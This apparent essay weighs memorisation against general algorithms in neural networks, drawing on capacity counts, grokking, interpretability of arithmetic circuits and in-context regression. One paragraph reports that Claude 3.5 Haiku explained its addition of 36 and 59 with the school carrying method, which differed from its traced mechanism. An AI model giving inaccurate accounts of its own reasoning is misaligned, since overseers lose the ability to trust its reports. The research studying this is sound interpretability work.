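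However, if the task were to add just two ten-digit numbers, a person with the same device would not be adding. One lookup would give the answer, and the method would not help with a longer list. When Levesque writes "Size matters", he means the size of the task, not of the table. A person can store every answer to a small enough task but has to break a larger one into parts, and a method that does this can usually handle longer lists as well. Book B would work for any list of numbers with perhaps one more page, but Book A never could, because it has a fixed number of pages.

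### How much anything could store

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, published two years earlier, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) made a similar argument about conversation. He first worked out how much information the universe could hold. Physics gives no way to store anything in a space smaller than about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, so he allowed one bit for each cube of that size, or 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could have affected any given place is smaller than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. That gives a limit of 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he generously rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. Other physical arguments he cites give much lower limits of 10¹²⁰ and 10⁹⁰ bits. Each total in Book A takes about 38 bits, so the book is too large even for the rounded-up figure.

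English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences of questions with a total length of about 670 characters. A judge can speak that many characters in under a minute. Even if the physical limit on the table's size were wrong by a thousand orders of magnitude, the judge would need only about four minutes.

A machine can pass a test of 100 questions with only 100 stored answers, though, if its makers know the questions in advance. Shieber therefore has the judge choose questions at random. If a machine can answer fewer than half of all possible questions, the probability that it gets more than three quarters of k random ones right is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A high score is thus very strong evidence that the machine can answer at least half of all possible questions, which is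 more answers than any list could hold.

The evidence is good only for someone who knows how the judge chose the questions. In what Shieber calls a "cooked demo", the judge keeps to topics that the machine can handle, and an outsider can't distinguish the transcript from that of a fair test. Test questions that have been on the web for years have a similar weakness.

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing the test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he shows that behaviour can reveal something about the inner process if the machine's storage is limited. The limit can be much smaller than the size of the universe. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) suggests restricting the machine's memory to within a factor of ten or so of a human's, so that it could not pass by rote.

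### Could a table think?

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes a different step, the claim that such a table would obviously lack intelligence. He agrees that the table could never exist. Even if the judge uses mostly the 10,000 most common words and types at most 500 characters at a time, there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn, so fifty turns give about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ conversations. (McDermott writes 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but the table would be impossible at either size.)

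Suppose someone has written a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. It reads a remark, works out a reply from its stored knowledge, updates that knowledge and starts again. In an hour it can repeat this loop only a limited number of times, with a limited number of possible remarks each time, so one could write out every case in advance. If the judge begins with "It's so sunny today", every input to the calculation is known, so one can run it ahead of time and keep only the result, perhaps a reply about the weather forecast. Doing this for every possible remark at every turn produces Block's table, a long list of instructions of the form "if the conversation so far is X, type Y".

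Compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, routinely make small changes of this kind to speed it up. No single change affects what the program does, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program's intelligence would disappear. He concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table.

One possible reply is that each change moves some of the thinking from the conversation to the time before it, until all of it happens beforehand. On this view, McDermott has shown that something must have done the thinking, but not that the table does it. Testing a language model does not require settling the question of mental states. The finished table answers by lookup, however clever the process that filled it in, and a model that worked the same way could not answer a question outside its table.

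### Counting what a network can store

A table of N entries with b bits each takes N × b bits. A neural network with P parameters (weights) that stores c bits in each can hold P × c bits. If N × b is greater than P × c, the network cannot be answering from a complete table. N, b and P are easy to find, but c has to be measured.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store by training small transformers on random sequences, which leave nothing to infer. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. After training, they added up −log₂ p over the tokens of each sequence, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This sum is the number of bits still needed to write the sequence down with the model's help, and the rest of the 704 bits is what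 the model had stored. As the number of training sequences increased, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off. They took the highest total as the model's capacity, which was 25.1 million bits for a model with 6.86 million parameters, or about 3.65 bits per parameter.

Their overall estimate is about 3.6 bits per parameter. The 16 models they list range from 2.86 to 3.94 and average 3.51. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only to 3.83. These are lower bounds, since models trained better might store more. They also come from models with at most about 20 million parameters, so applying them to a model with a trillion is a long extrapolation.

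Other measurements are of the same order but do not agree closely. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that earlier results range from 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to its own transformers and measured only 0.78 bits.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed number of bits per parameter understates what networks can store, because earlier researchers trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. They looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, showing it each fact up to 40,000 times. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the width the network needed grew only logarithmically.

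The parameters that grew so slowly don't include the embedding table, which holds a separate list of numbers for every entity and grew along with the facts, so this result doesn't undermine the count. Morris and colleagues also point out that a model cannot contain more information about its training data than its parameters can hold. With 16-bit parameters, c is therefore at most 16, whatever the training method.

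Adding two five-digit numbers, an example not taken from these papers, shows what the count can rule out. There are 10⁵ such numbers if leading zeros are allowed, so there are 10¹⁰ pairs, and each sum takes log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6, bits to store.

| Task | Entries | Bits per entry | Bits in the table | Parameters needed at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 5-digit numbers | 10¹⁰ | 17.6 | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 49 billion |
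| Two 6-digit numbers | 10¹² | 20.9 | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 5.8 trillion |
| Twenty 10-digit numbers | 10²⁰⁰ | 37.5 | 3.8 × 10²⁰¹ | 10²⁰¹ |

A model with a trillion parameters could hold 3.6 × 10¹² bits, which is twenty times the space required to store the five-digit sums but only about a sixth of the space required for the six-digit sums. If it relied on lookup alone, it would get about a sixth of the six-digit sums right. Llama 3.2 1B, with its 1.23 billion parameters, could store all the four-digit sums but not all the five-digit ones.

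Because a + b equals b + a, a table for six-digit addition could leave out half of its entries and shrink to about 10¹³ bits. That is still more than the measured capacity, but less than the ceiling of 1.6 × 10¹³ bits for a trillion 16-bit parameters. Seven-digit numbers are a safer test, because even half the table takes 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bits.

A model must also be trained on the answers before it can store them, and this may be the tighter limit. Basareh and colleagues cite experiments in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100. Showing a model every five-digit sum 1,000 times would take 10 trillion examples, more than the 9 trillion tokens in Llama 3.2 1B's training text. Larger models need less repetition, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that some can store a sequence after a single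 presentation. Even then, the training text would have to contain nearly all ten billion sums, which seems very unlikely for ordinary writing.

All these figures treat the answers as unrelated facts. Sums are related, and a program of a few lines can produce them all. Networks can also save space when facts follow a pattern. Basareh and colleagues found that their transformers stored more facts when the relations were symmetric, so that each fact implied its reverse. If a network gives more correct answers than it has room to store, it must be using some regularity in them, but the count doesn't show which one.

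### Between the table and the procedure

Levesque writes that once lookup is impossible, "the only alternative" is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. He would call the procedure addition, however odd it looked, if it worked for any list of numbers or could easily be made to. But a method can take the numbers apart and still fail on some lists.

Block had already suggested something similar. He thought a machine might imitate an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads things, with a few stored conversations and "a bag of tricks". McDermott objects that nobody has ever produced such tricks, and that if any programming technique counts as a trick, then every program is a table with tricks added. For example, a program could store the judge's name once instead of keeping a separate set of conversations for every possible name. This saves an enormous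 amount of space, but the program now keeps track of a fact about the judge, which is part of what a person does in a conversation.

McDermott may well be right that no short list of tricks would be enough for conversation, but it is easy to find one that nearly works for adding six-digit numbers. A program can split each number into two three-digit halves and use a table that stores the sum of every pair of three-digit numbers, with and without an extra 1 carried in. The table has two million entries, which fit into about 6 million parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter. To decide whether to carry a 1 from the right-hand halves to the left, the program checks only whether the first digits of the right-hand halves add up to 10 or more.

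This rule goes wrong only when the two digits add up to exactly 9 and the digits after them carry. For 123,456 + 654,578, it gives 777,034 instead of 778,034. It is right on 95% of random six-digit sums, although a complete table would not fit into a trillion parameters.

A test of 1,000 random sums would almost certainly expose the rule, but the rule is easy to improve. If it also checks the next digit whenever the first two add up to 9, it fails on only 0.45% of sums and has a 64% chance of getting 100 in a row right. If it checks the last digit as well, it never fails, and it has become ordinary addition. The heuristic can therefore turn into the real procedure in steps, with fewer errors at each one. A tester who suspects this shortcut can choose sums that make it fail, but a trained network may use shortcuts that nobody has thought of, and finding those requires looking at how the network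 adds.

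## How neural networks add

The clearest evidence of how neural networks add comes from a task small enough for a network to memorise every answer. At first, the networks did memorise the answers they saw in training.

### Perfect on old questions, hopeless on new ones

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, much as a clock goes from 12 back to 1. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so a table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits. At the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured, a transformer with 227,000 weights could store about nine times that many bits.

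In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of such a table and tested them on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input contained no information about its digits or size. In the best-known example, the task was division modulo 97 and the training set was half the table. The network answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on new questions barely improved until 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to answer nearly all of them correctly. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

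The long delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough. With more data, the scores on training questions and new questions rose together. For some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised the training questions but never learnt to answer new ones, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network had learnt by the end of this process. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113. It soon got every training pair right, and after about 10,000 passes through the training set it was nearly perfect on the other 70%.

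The network treats each number as an angle and adds the angles. It does this with two identities from school trigonometry, which give the sine and cosine of a total from those of its parts:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Adding 10 and 5 on a 12-hour clock is a small example. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. Their cosines are 0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives the cosine of the sum as −0.43 + 0.43 = 0, and the second gives the sine as 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock, which is the correct sum on a clock.

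The network then gives every possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the angle between it and the total. On the clock, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to 1 to distinguish reliably. The network therefore uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart, and adds up the scores. If the circles have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

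The evidence for this account is unusually complete. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single circle. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity of those neurons with values from the formulas, the training penalty on the network's predictions rose by only 3% and its accuracy stayed the same. Removing any one of the five circles from the output made the predictions much worse. Removing everything else from the output lowered the penalty by 70%, so the rest had been slightly hindering the network.

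This method uses a stored table, but no digits or carrying. The network keeps the sines and cosines of all 113 numbers in its weights and looks them up at the start of each calculation. The table has one entry for each number instead of one for each pair, and the rest of the procedure works for pairs the network has never seen.

### What happened before the jump

Nanda and colleagues used the finished algorithm to study earlier stages of training. They measured how well the network did when they kept only the five circles in its output, and how well it did on the training pairs when they removed those circles. Removing the circles should barely affect a network that relied on memorised answers, but should make one that relied on rotation fail.

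| Passes through the training set | Penalty on new pairs | Penalty with only the five circles | Penalty on training pairs without the five circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

From about pass 1,400, the network's answers to the training pairs depended more and more on rotation, although its performance on new pairs had not improved. The general method was in place well before test accuracy jumped. The jump came when the network lost the memorised answers, which had been interfering with that method. Anyone judging the network by its test score during the long plateau would have wrongly concluded that it was only memorising.

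Researchers need the finished circuit to derive these measures, so they can't use them to predict when an unfamiliar network will improve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive them at the end of training and then apply them retroactively.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Both methods answer the training pairs correctly, but rotation needs smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or some other pressure of this kind. But the network in Power and colleagues' million-step example eventually generalised without weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the only cause. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also trace the delay to the overall size of the weights. They produced grokking on tasks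 with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers also used the theory of two competing circuits to predict "ungrokking", and then observed it. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on too little data.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks that give the same answers may still calculate them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that they represented the numbers as points on a circle. Some networks added by rotating around the circle (the clock algorithm), while others used the point halfway between the two numbers (the pizza algorithm).

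On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 1 and 2 is near the rim, at 45° clockwise from 12. The point halfway between 10 and 5 is nearer the centre, on the opposite side, at 225°. Both pairs add up to 3 on the clock, where 15 is the same as 3, and the halfway points of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on this one line through the centre. Every other total has its own line, so a network can find the total by working out which line is nearest to the halfway point. The points nearest to a given line form two opposite slices of the circle, which is why the method is called the pizza algorithm.

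The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway points between 1 and 7 and between 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the totals are different. Networks get around this by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. This weakness helps to identify the algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, it got 32.8% of the pairs right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A clock network with three circles got every pair right. The formula for the pizza algorithm also explained 99% of the variation in the pizza network's outputs, against 75% for the clock formula.

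Whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm depends on its design. The clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two numbers, which attention layers can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which an MLP layer can easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues gradually reduced the influence of attention, networks switched sharply from clock to pizza.

All these networks answered every unseen pair correctly. A perfect score on unseen pairs rules out a table of answers, because the network never had those answers to store, but it doesn't show which method the network used. The method may be one that nobody has described. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some of the others arranged them along a line or a complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks'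 methods for later study.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four models answer short questions such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model does not receive the digits separately. It could also easily store a table of sums this small, so comparing the number of possible sums with the model's capacity cannot rule out lookup.

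Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different question and measured how the answer changed. They then kept only the components that mattered and set the rest to their average values. The reduced model retained 96% of the full model's performance, by a measure based on the score it gave to the right answer. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

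Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others, for example, respond when the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those of even numbers, and a third those of numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit all three rules, and of these only 158 fits a fourth rule that raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 160.

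An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. That figure is somewhat generous, because an overlap of 60% counted as a match and the researchers had chosen the types by looking at the neurons. Switching neurons off gave better evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the questions that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and usually fell less on other questions. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the models, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a question brought accuracy close to zero.

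The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. When Llama 3 8B got a question wrong, plenty of heuristics applied, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker.

In Pythia, the rules built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. This looks unlike grokking, but an earlier phase of memorising could have gone unnoticed, because the earliest version examined, after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, was already good at arithmetic.

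### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied nearly the same models and concluded that the models do use an algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on adding two numbers below 100. Llama got 98.0% of the 10,000 sums right, and the other two each got about 80%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models represent a number a by its size and its positions on four circles:

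a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Positions on a circle with period T repeat every T numbers. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. With a single circle, the shape would be a helix that winds round like a spring as the numbers increase.

To test this in GPT-J, the researchers gave the model a sum with the first number changed, then restored the internal representation of the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34. When they put in only the nine values of the helix, the score rose by 7.21, or 86% as much. Nine values chosen by a standard statistical method to summarise the representation raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial in the first number raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no effect.

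Attention layers move the two helices to the position of the equals sign. There, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Replacing the real inputs to the important neurons with values from helix-based formulas preserved about 75% of the accuracy.

Kantamneni and Tegmark have stronger evidence for how the models represent numbers than for how they add them. They suspect that the model combines the two helices with trigonometric identities, as the small networks do, but they could not isolate that calculation. The helix for the total also accounted for less of the behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models.

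The two accounts are more similar than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues would describe a neuron that responds whenever the total ends in 8 as following a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading a position on the circle with period 10. The two groups disagree about whether such rules are a loose collection or parts of one system.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

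In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using the same simplified stand-in for the model as in the Dallas example. They found two main paths running at the same time. One estimates the total at about 92, using a representation for "something near 36 plus something near 60". The other looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

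The model needs the lookup step because a single unit in an MLP layer cannot detect, directly from the two numbers, all the pairs that make a given total and no others. A unit adds up weighted inputs and becomes active if the result is above a threshold. Suppose one unit takes both numbers directly as input and is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Together, those two sums have the same inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the unit must also be active for at least one of these, although neither makes 5. The model therefore has to detect particular combinations first, such as "6 and 9".

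To check the two paths, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of some representations in the real model. Reversing "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, with the tens digit intact. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91. Reversing the lookup step spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers. When they reversed the rough sizes of the two numbers, the size path weakened but the last-digit path kept working. These results are good evidence that the paths are separate, but not that the model treats the altered digit as some other specific digit. Ameisen and colleagues point out that 98 would be the expected answer if the 6 had turned into a 9, but the same reasoning predicts that reversing "ends in 9" would give 92, not 91.

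Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also uses the entry for 6 and 9 in text that does not pose an arithmetic question. The entry is active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6 and should end at minute 45. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model adds the volume number to a year ending in 9 to predict that the volume appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A memorised answer to "36 + 59" would not help in these cases. The model has memorised a small table of last digits that it uses in many calculations, much like the 10×10 table in Levesque's Book B.

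When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but it did not appear in the trace. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence about its method, even when the answer is right and the explanation describes a valid way to reach it.

### One adder for numbers, months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that the rules form a system, at least in one model. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. The neurons fall into groups, each of which calculates the position of the total on a circle with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Switching off the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other MLP neurons instead,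 which make up over 99% of those in the layer, left accuracy at 86%. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons for odd and even, the model gave more probability to the numbers just above and below the right answer.

The same neurons work out what month comes six months after August. The model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Although it represents the months in a circle, it does not add by going round that circle, as the small networks do with their circle of 113 numbers. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they copied a result from a question about months into an addition problem, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, though sometimes with 100 added. The extra 100 can arise because all six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position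 on every circle.

On some questions that the model got wrong, such as what comes twenty months after October, it often computed the correct total internally (10 + 20 = 30) but converted it to the wrong month, so a wrong answer does not always mean that the addition failed. Finding a suitable shape inside a network, such as the circle of months, does not prove that the network uses it to calculate.

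Feucht and colleagues do not assume that other models use the same mechanism, but *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a small transformer also shares a circuit between tasks, using it to add both plain numbers and variables with assigned values. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects to the phrase "the addition circuit" because it covers several parallel calculations, each ambiguous alone, that together give a definite answer. On this view, the bag of heuristics and the algorithm can be the same thing described at two levels. That seems right for small sums, where simple rules together form a system that works for nearly every pair of numbers.

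### Longer sums

The method Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for 36 + 59 would not work for long numbers unless it were extended. To pick the right number with a given last digit, the model needs an estimate within 5 of the true total. For two-digit numbers that takes only moderate precision, but for ten-digit numbers the error must be less than one part in a billion. A model has to break such a sum into pieces and carry between them.

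*Close enough?* (2026) summarises evidence that language models add using separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a model reads "347" as a single token. In sums of about ten digits, the typical error is off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. The six-digit shortcut described earlier also fails at the carry, but because it ignores some of the digits that determine whether to carry.

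A test on unseen two-digit sums would not distinguish column addition, rotation and an estimate combined with a last digit, because each method can get every sum right. Longer sums in which a carry depends on many digits are better for telling the methods apart, because they begin to make different mistakes.

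## Linear regression from examples in the prompt

The addition tests all have one fixed rule, which a network can learn once and keep. In linear regression from examples, every prompt has its own hidden rule, which the model has to work out from the examples. The task has two exact answers to compare the model's predictions with: the best prediction for a model that has stored its training tasks, and the best prediction for one that has learnt the general method.

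### A new rule for every prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set up the standard version of the task. Each prompt has a hidden list of 20 coefficients, w, and each input, x, is a list of 20 numbers. The output is

y = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The prompt gives some inputs with their outputs and then a new input, whose output the model has to predict. The researchers drew the coefficients and inputs at random from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights only on such prompts, drawing new coefficients for each one.

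Twenty examples are enough for least squares, the usual method, to solve for 20 coefficients exactly. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

The model was trained on 32 million lists of coefficients. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among them would give an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt, over 300 times the model's error. When they used only 10,000 lists in training, the best match would have given an error of about 0.5, but the model did almost as well as before. Recalling the best match therefore can't explain the model's accuracy, even if the network had stored every list.

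The model was not doing exactly least squares, though. Tripling the size of the inputs raised its error after 40 examples to 0.58, while least squares would still have made no error. The check also covers only a model that picks a single stored list, and a model that blends several might do better.

### Two exact answers

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used the formula for the best possible blend as a benchmark. They worked with 8 coefficients and up to 16 examples, and added random noise with a variance of 0.25 to each output, whereas Garg and colleagues had trained on exact outputs. They also limited training to M tasks, where a task is one list of coefficients. For each training sequence, they picked one of the M tasks at random and drew new inputs and noise, so the model never saw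 the same sequence twice but saw the same tasks repeatedly if M was small.

The memorising predictor assumes that the hidden task is one of the M training tasks. It estimates the coefficients as a weighted average of the stored lists:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

The inner sum runs over the examples in the prompt, σ² is the variance of the noise, and the pᵢ add up to 1. A stored task gets more weight if it fits the examples better.

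The generalising predictor assumes that the task could be any list of coefficients from the bell curve. Its estimate is

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the example inputs, y is the list of their outputs and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a pull towards zero to allow for the noise. Both predictors then answer ŵ·x for the new input.

With one coefficient, the task is to estimate the slope of a line through the origin. Suppose the stored slopes are +1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt has one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5. The slope +1 misses the output by 0.5 and gets a weight proportional to exp(−0.25/0.5) = 0.607. The slope −1 misses by 1.5 and gets exp(−2.25/0.5) = 0.011. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the memorising predictor estimates a slope of 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.96. Ridge regression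 gives xy/(x² + σ²) = 0.5/1.25 = 0.40.

If the prompt had ten identical examples, ridge regression would estimate a slope of 0.49, close to the slope that best fits them. The memorising predictor would put almost all its probability on 1, because it can only assign probability to the slopes it has stored. The table shows the average squared error in the estimated slope after one example at x = 1.

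| Predictor | True slope is +1 or −1 | True slope comes from the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Ridge | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Each predictor is the best possible one for its own column, and both follow Bayes' rule exactly. (Raventós and colleagues trained on squared error, for which the best answer is the mean of the posterior predictive.) The predictors differ in their priors, since one puts all its probability on the stored tasks and the other spreads it over every possible task. A model that matches Bayes' rule perfectly may therefore have memorised every task it was trained on. The match is evidence against memorisation only if it is with a named prior that covers tasks the model has not seen.

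### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences, varying the number of tasks they came from. Up to about 64 tasks, the model's error closely followed that of the memorising predictor. The model did as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones.

With more training tasks, the model's predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. The memorising predictor's do too, because a large enough set of stored tasks approximates the bell curve, but the model needed far fewer tasks. It did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks, but its error on the training tasks was slightly higher than it could have been.

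The researchers then increased the number of sequences per task without adding new tasks. Up to a threshold between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, the extra training pushed the model towards memorising them. Above the threshold, it brought the model closer to ridge, even though one would expect more practice on the same tasks to encourage memorisation.

Raventós and colleagues also tested the model on tasks halfway between two training tasks. With 2⁵ training tasks, the model did as badly on these as the memorising predictor, and with 2¹⁵ it did as well as ridge. The memorising predictor did worse than ridge on them at every number of training tasks tested.

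Several changes moved the threshold:

- A smaller model, with four layers and half the width, had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Making this model deeper or wider raised its threshold, but making the larger model wider had no effect.
- Weight decay, which favoured the general method in modular addition, lowered the threshold here. It also made the predictions less accurate.
- Raising the number of coefficients from 8 to 16 and then 32 roughly doubled the threshold each time. This is slow growth, because the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially.

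Training the smaller model for four times as long did not move the threshold. Below the threshold, the model first approached ridge regression, then moved towards the memorising predictor. This turning point came later in training when there were more tasks. The delay grew roughly in proportion to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks made the turning point come about twice as late.

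A rough count, which is not in the paper, suggests that the larger model had enough room to store all 2¹⁵ tasks. Its layers have about 1.6 million weights, enough for 5.7 million bits at the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured. The tasks have 262,144 coefficients in total, which leaves about 21 bits for each. However, the model also needs weights to compare the examples with the stored tasks, and this may be the harder part.

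Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the model could be storing the tasks imprecisely. They replaced each stored task in the memorising predictor with a small bell curve around it and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still beat this predictor, so imprecise storage is not enough to explain its success.

### Three tasks and one measure

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in regression and two other tasks. In one of the other two, each sequence lists the colours of balls drawn from an urn, and the model predicts the next colour. The memorising predictor works out which of the training urns the balls probably came from. The generalising predictor adds 1 to the count of each colour and divides by the new total. If there are eight colours and 5 of 10 balls were red, it gives red a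 probability of 6/18, or 1/3.

The other task is classification. The prompt shows a series of items, each labelled 0 or 1, and then a distorted copy of one of them. The memorising predictor uses only the labels it has stored for similar items, while the generalising predictor uses the labels of similar items in the prompt.

To place a model h between the generalising predictor G and the memorising predictor M, the researchers used a relative distance:

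½ × [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)]

Here d measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The result is 0 if the model matches G and 1 if it matches M. The result can mislead on its own, because a model equally far from both gets 0.5 however large that distance is. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also report the absolute distances, which show that one of the two predictors describes the models well under most conditions.

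The number of training tasks ranged from 4 to 4,096 across models. Models trained on few tasks soon came to resemble the memorising predictor, while those trained on many often stayed close to the generalising one for the whole run. In between, models generalised first and memorised later, the reverse of the order in modular addition. Memorising had no lasting advantage there because both methods fitted the training questions perfectly. In the regression task, the memorising predictor always does better on the training tasks (first column of the table), so training keeps pushing the models towards it.

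### Why the general method can come first

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the order as a trade-off between loss (the training penalty) and complexity. The memorising predictor has the lower loss on the training tasks, but it is more complex because it needs a record of every task. They treat training as if it were itself Bayesian, with the two predictors as the hypotheses. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

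η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK

where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the loss. ΔK is the extra complexity of memorising, after raising the complexity of each predictor to a power β. The numbers α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the trained models. The formula then predicts a blend of the two predictors' answers, with a share of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) for the memorising one.

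Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the general method is ahead. As N grows, the loss term catches up, and the balance tips when η reaches zero, at

N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

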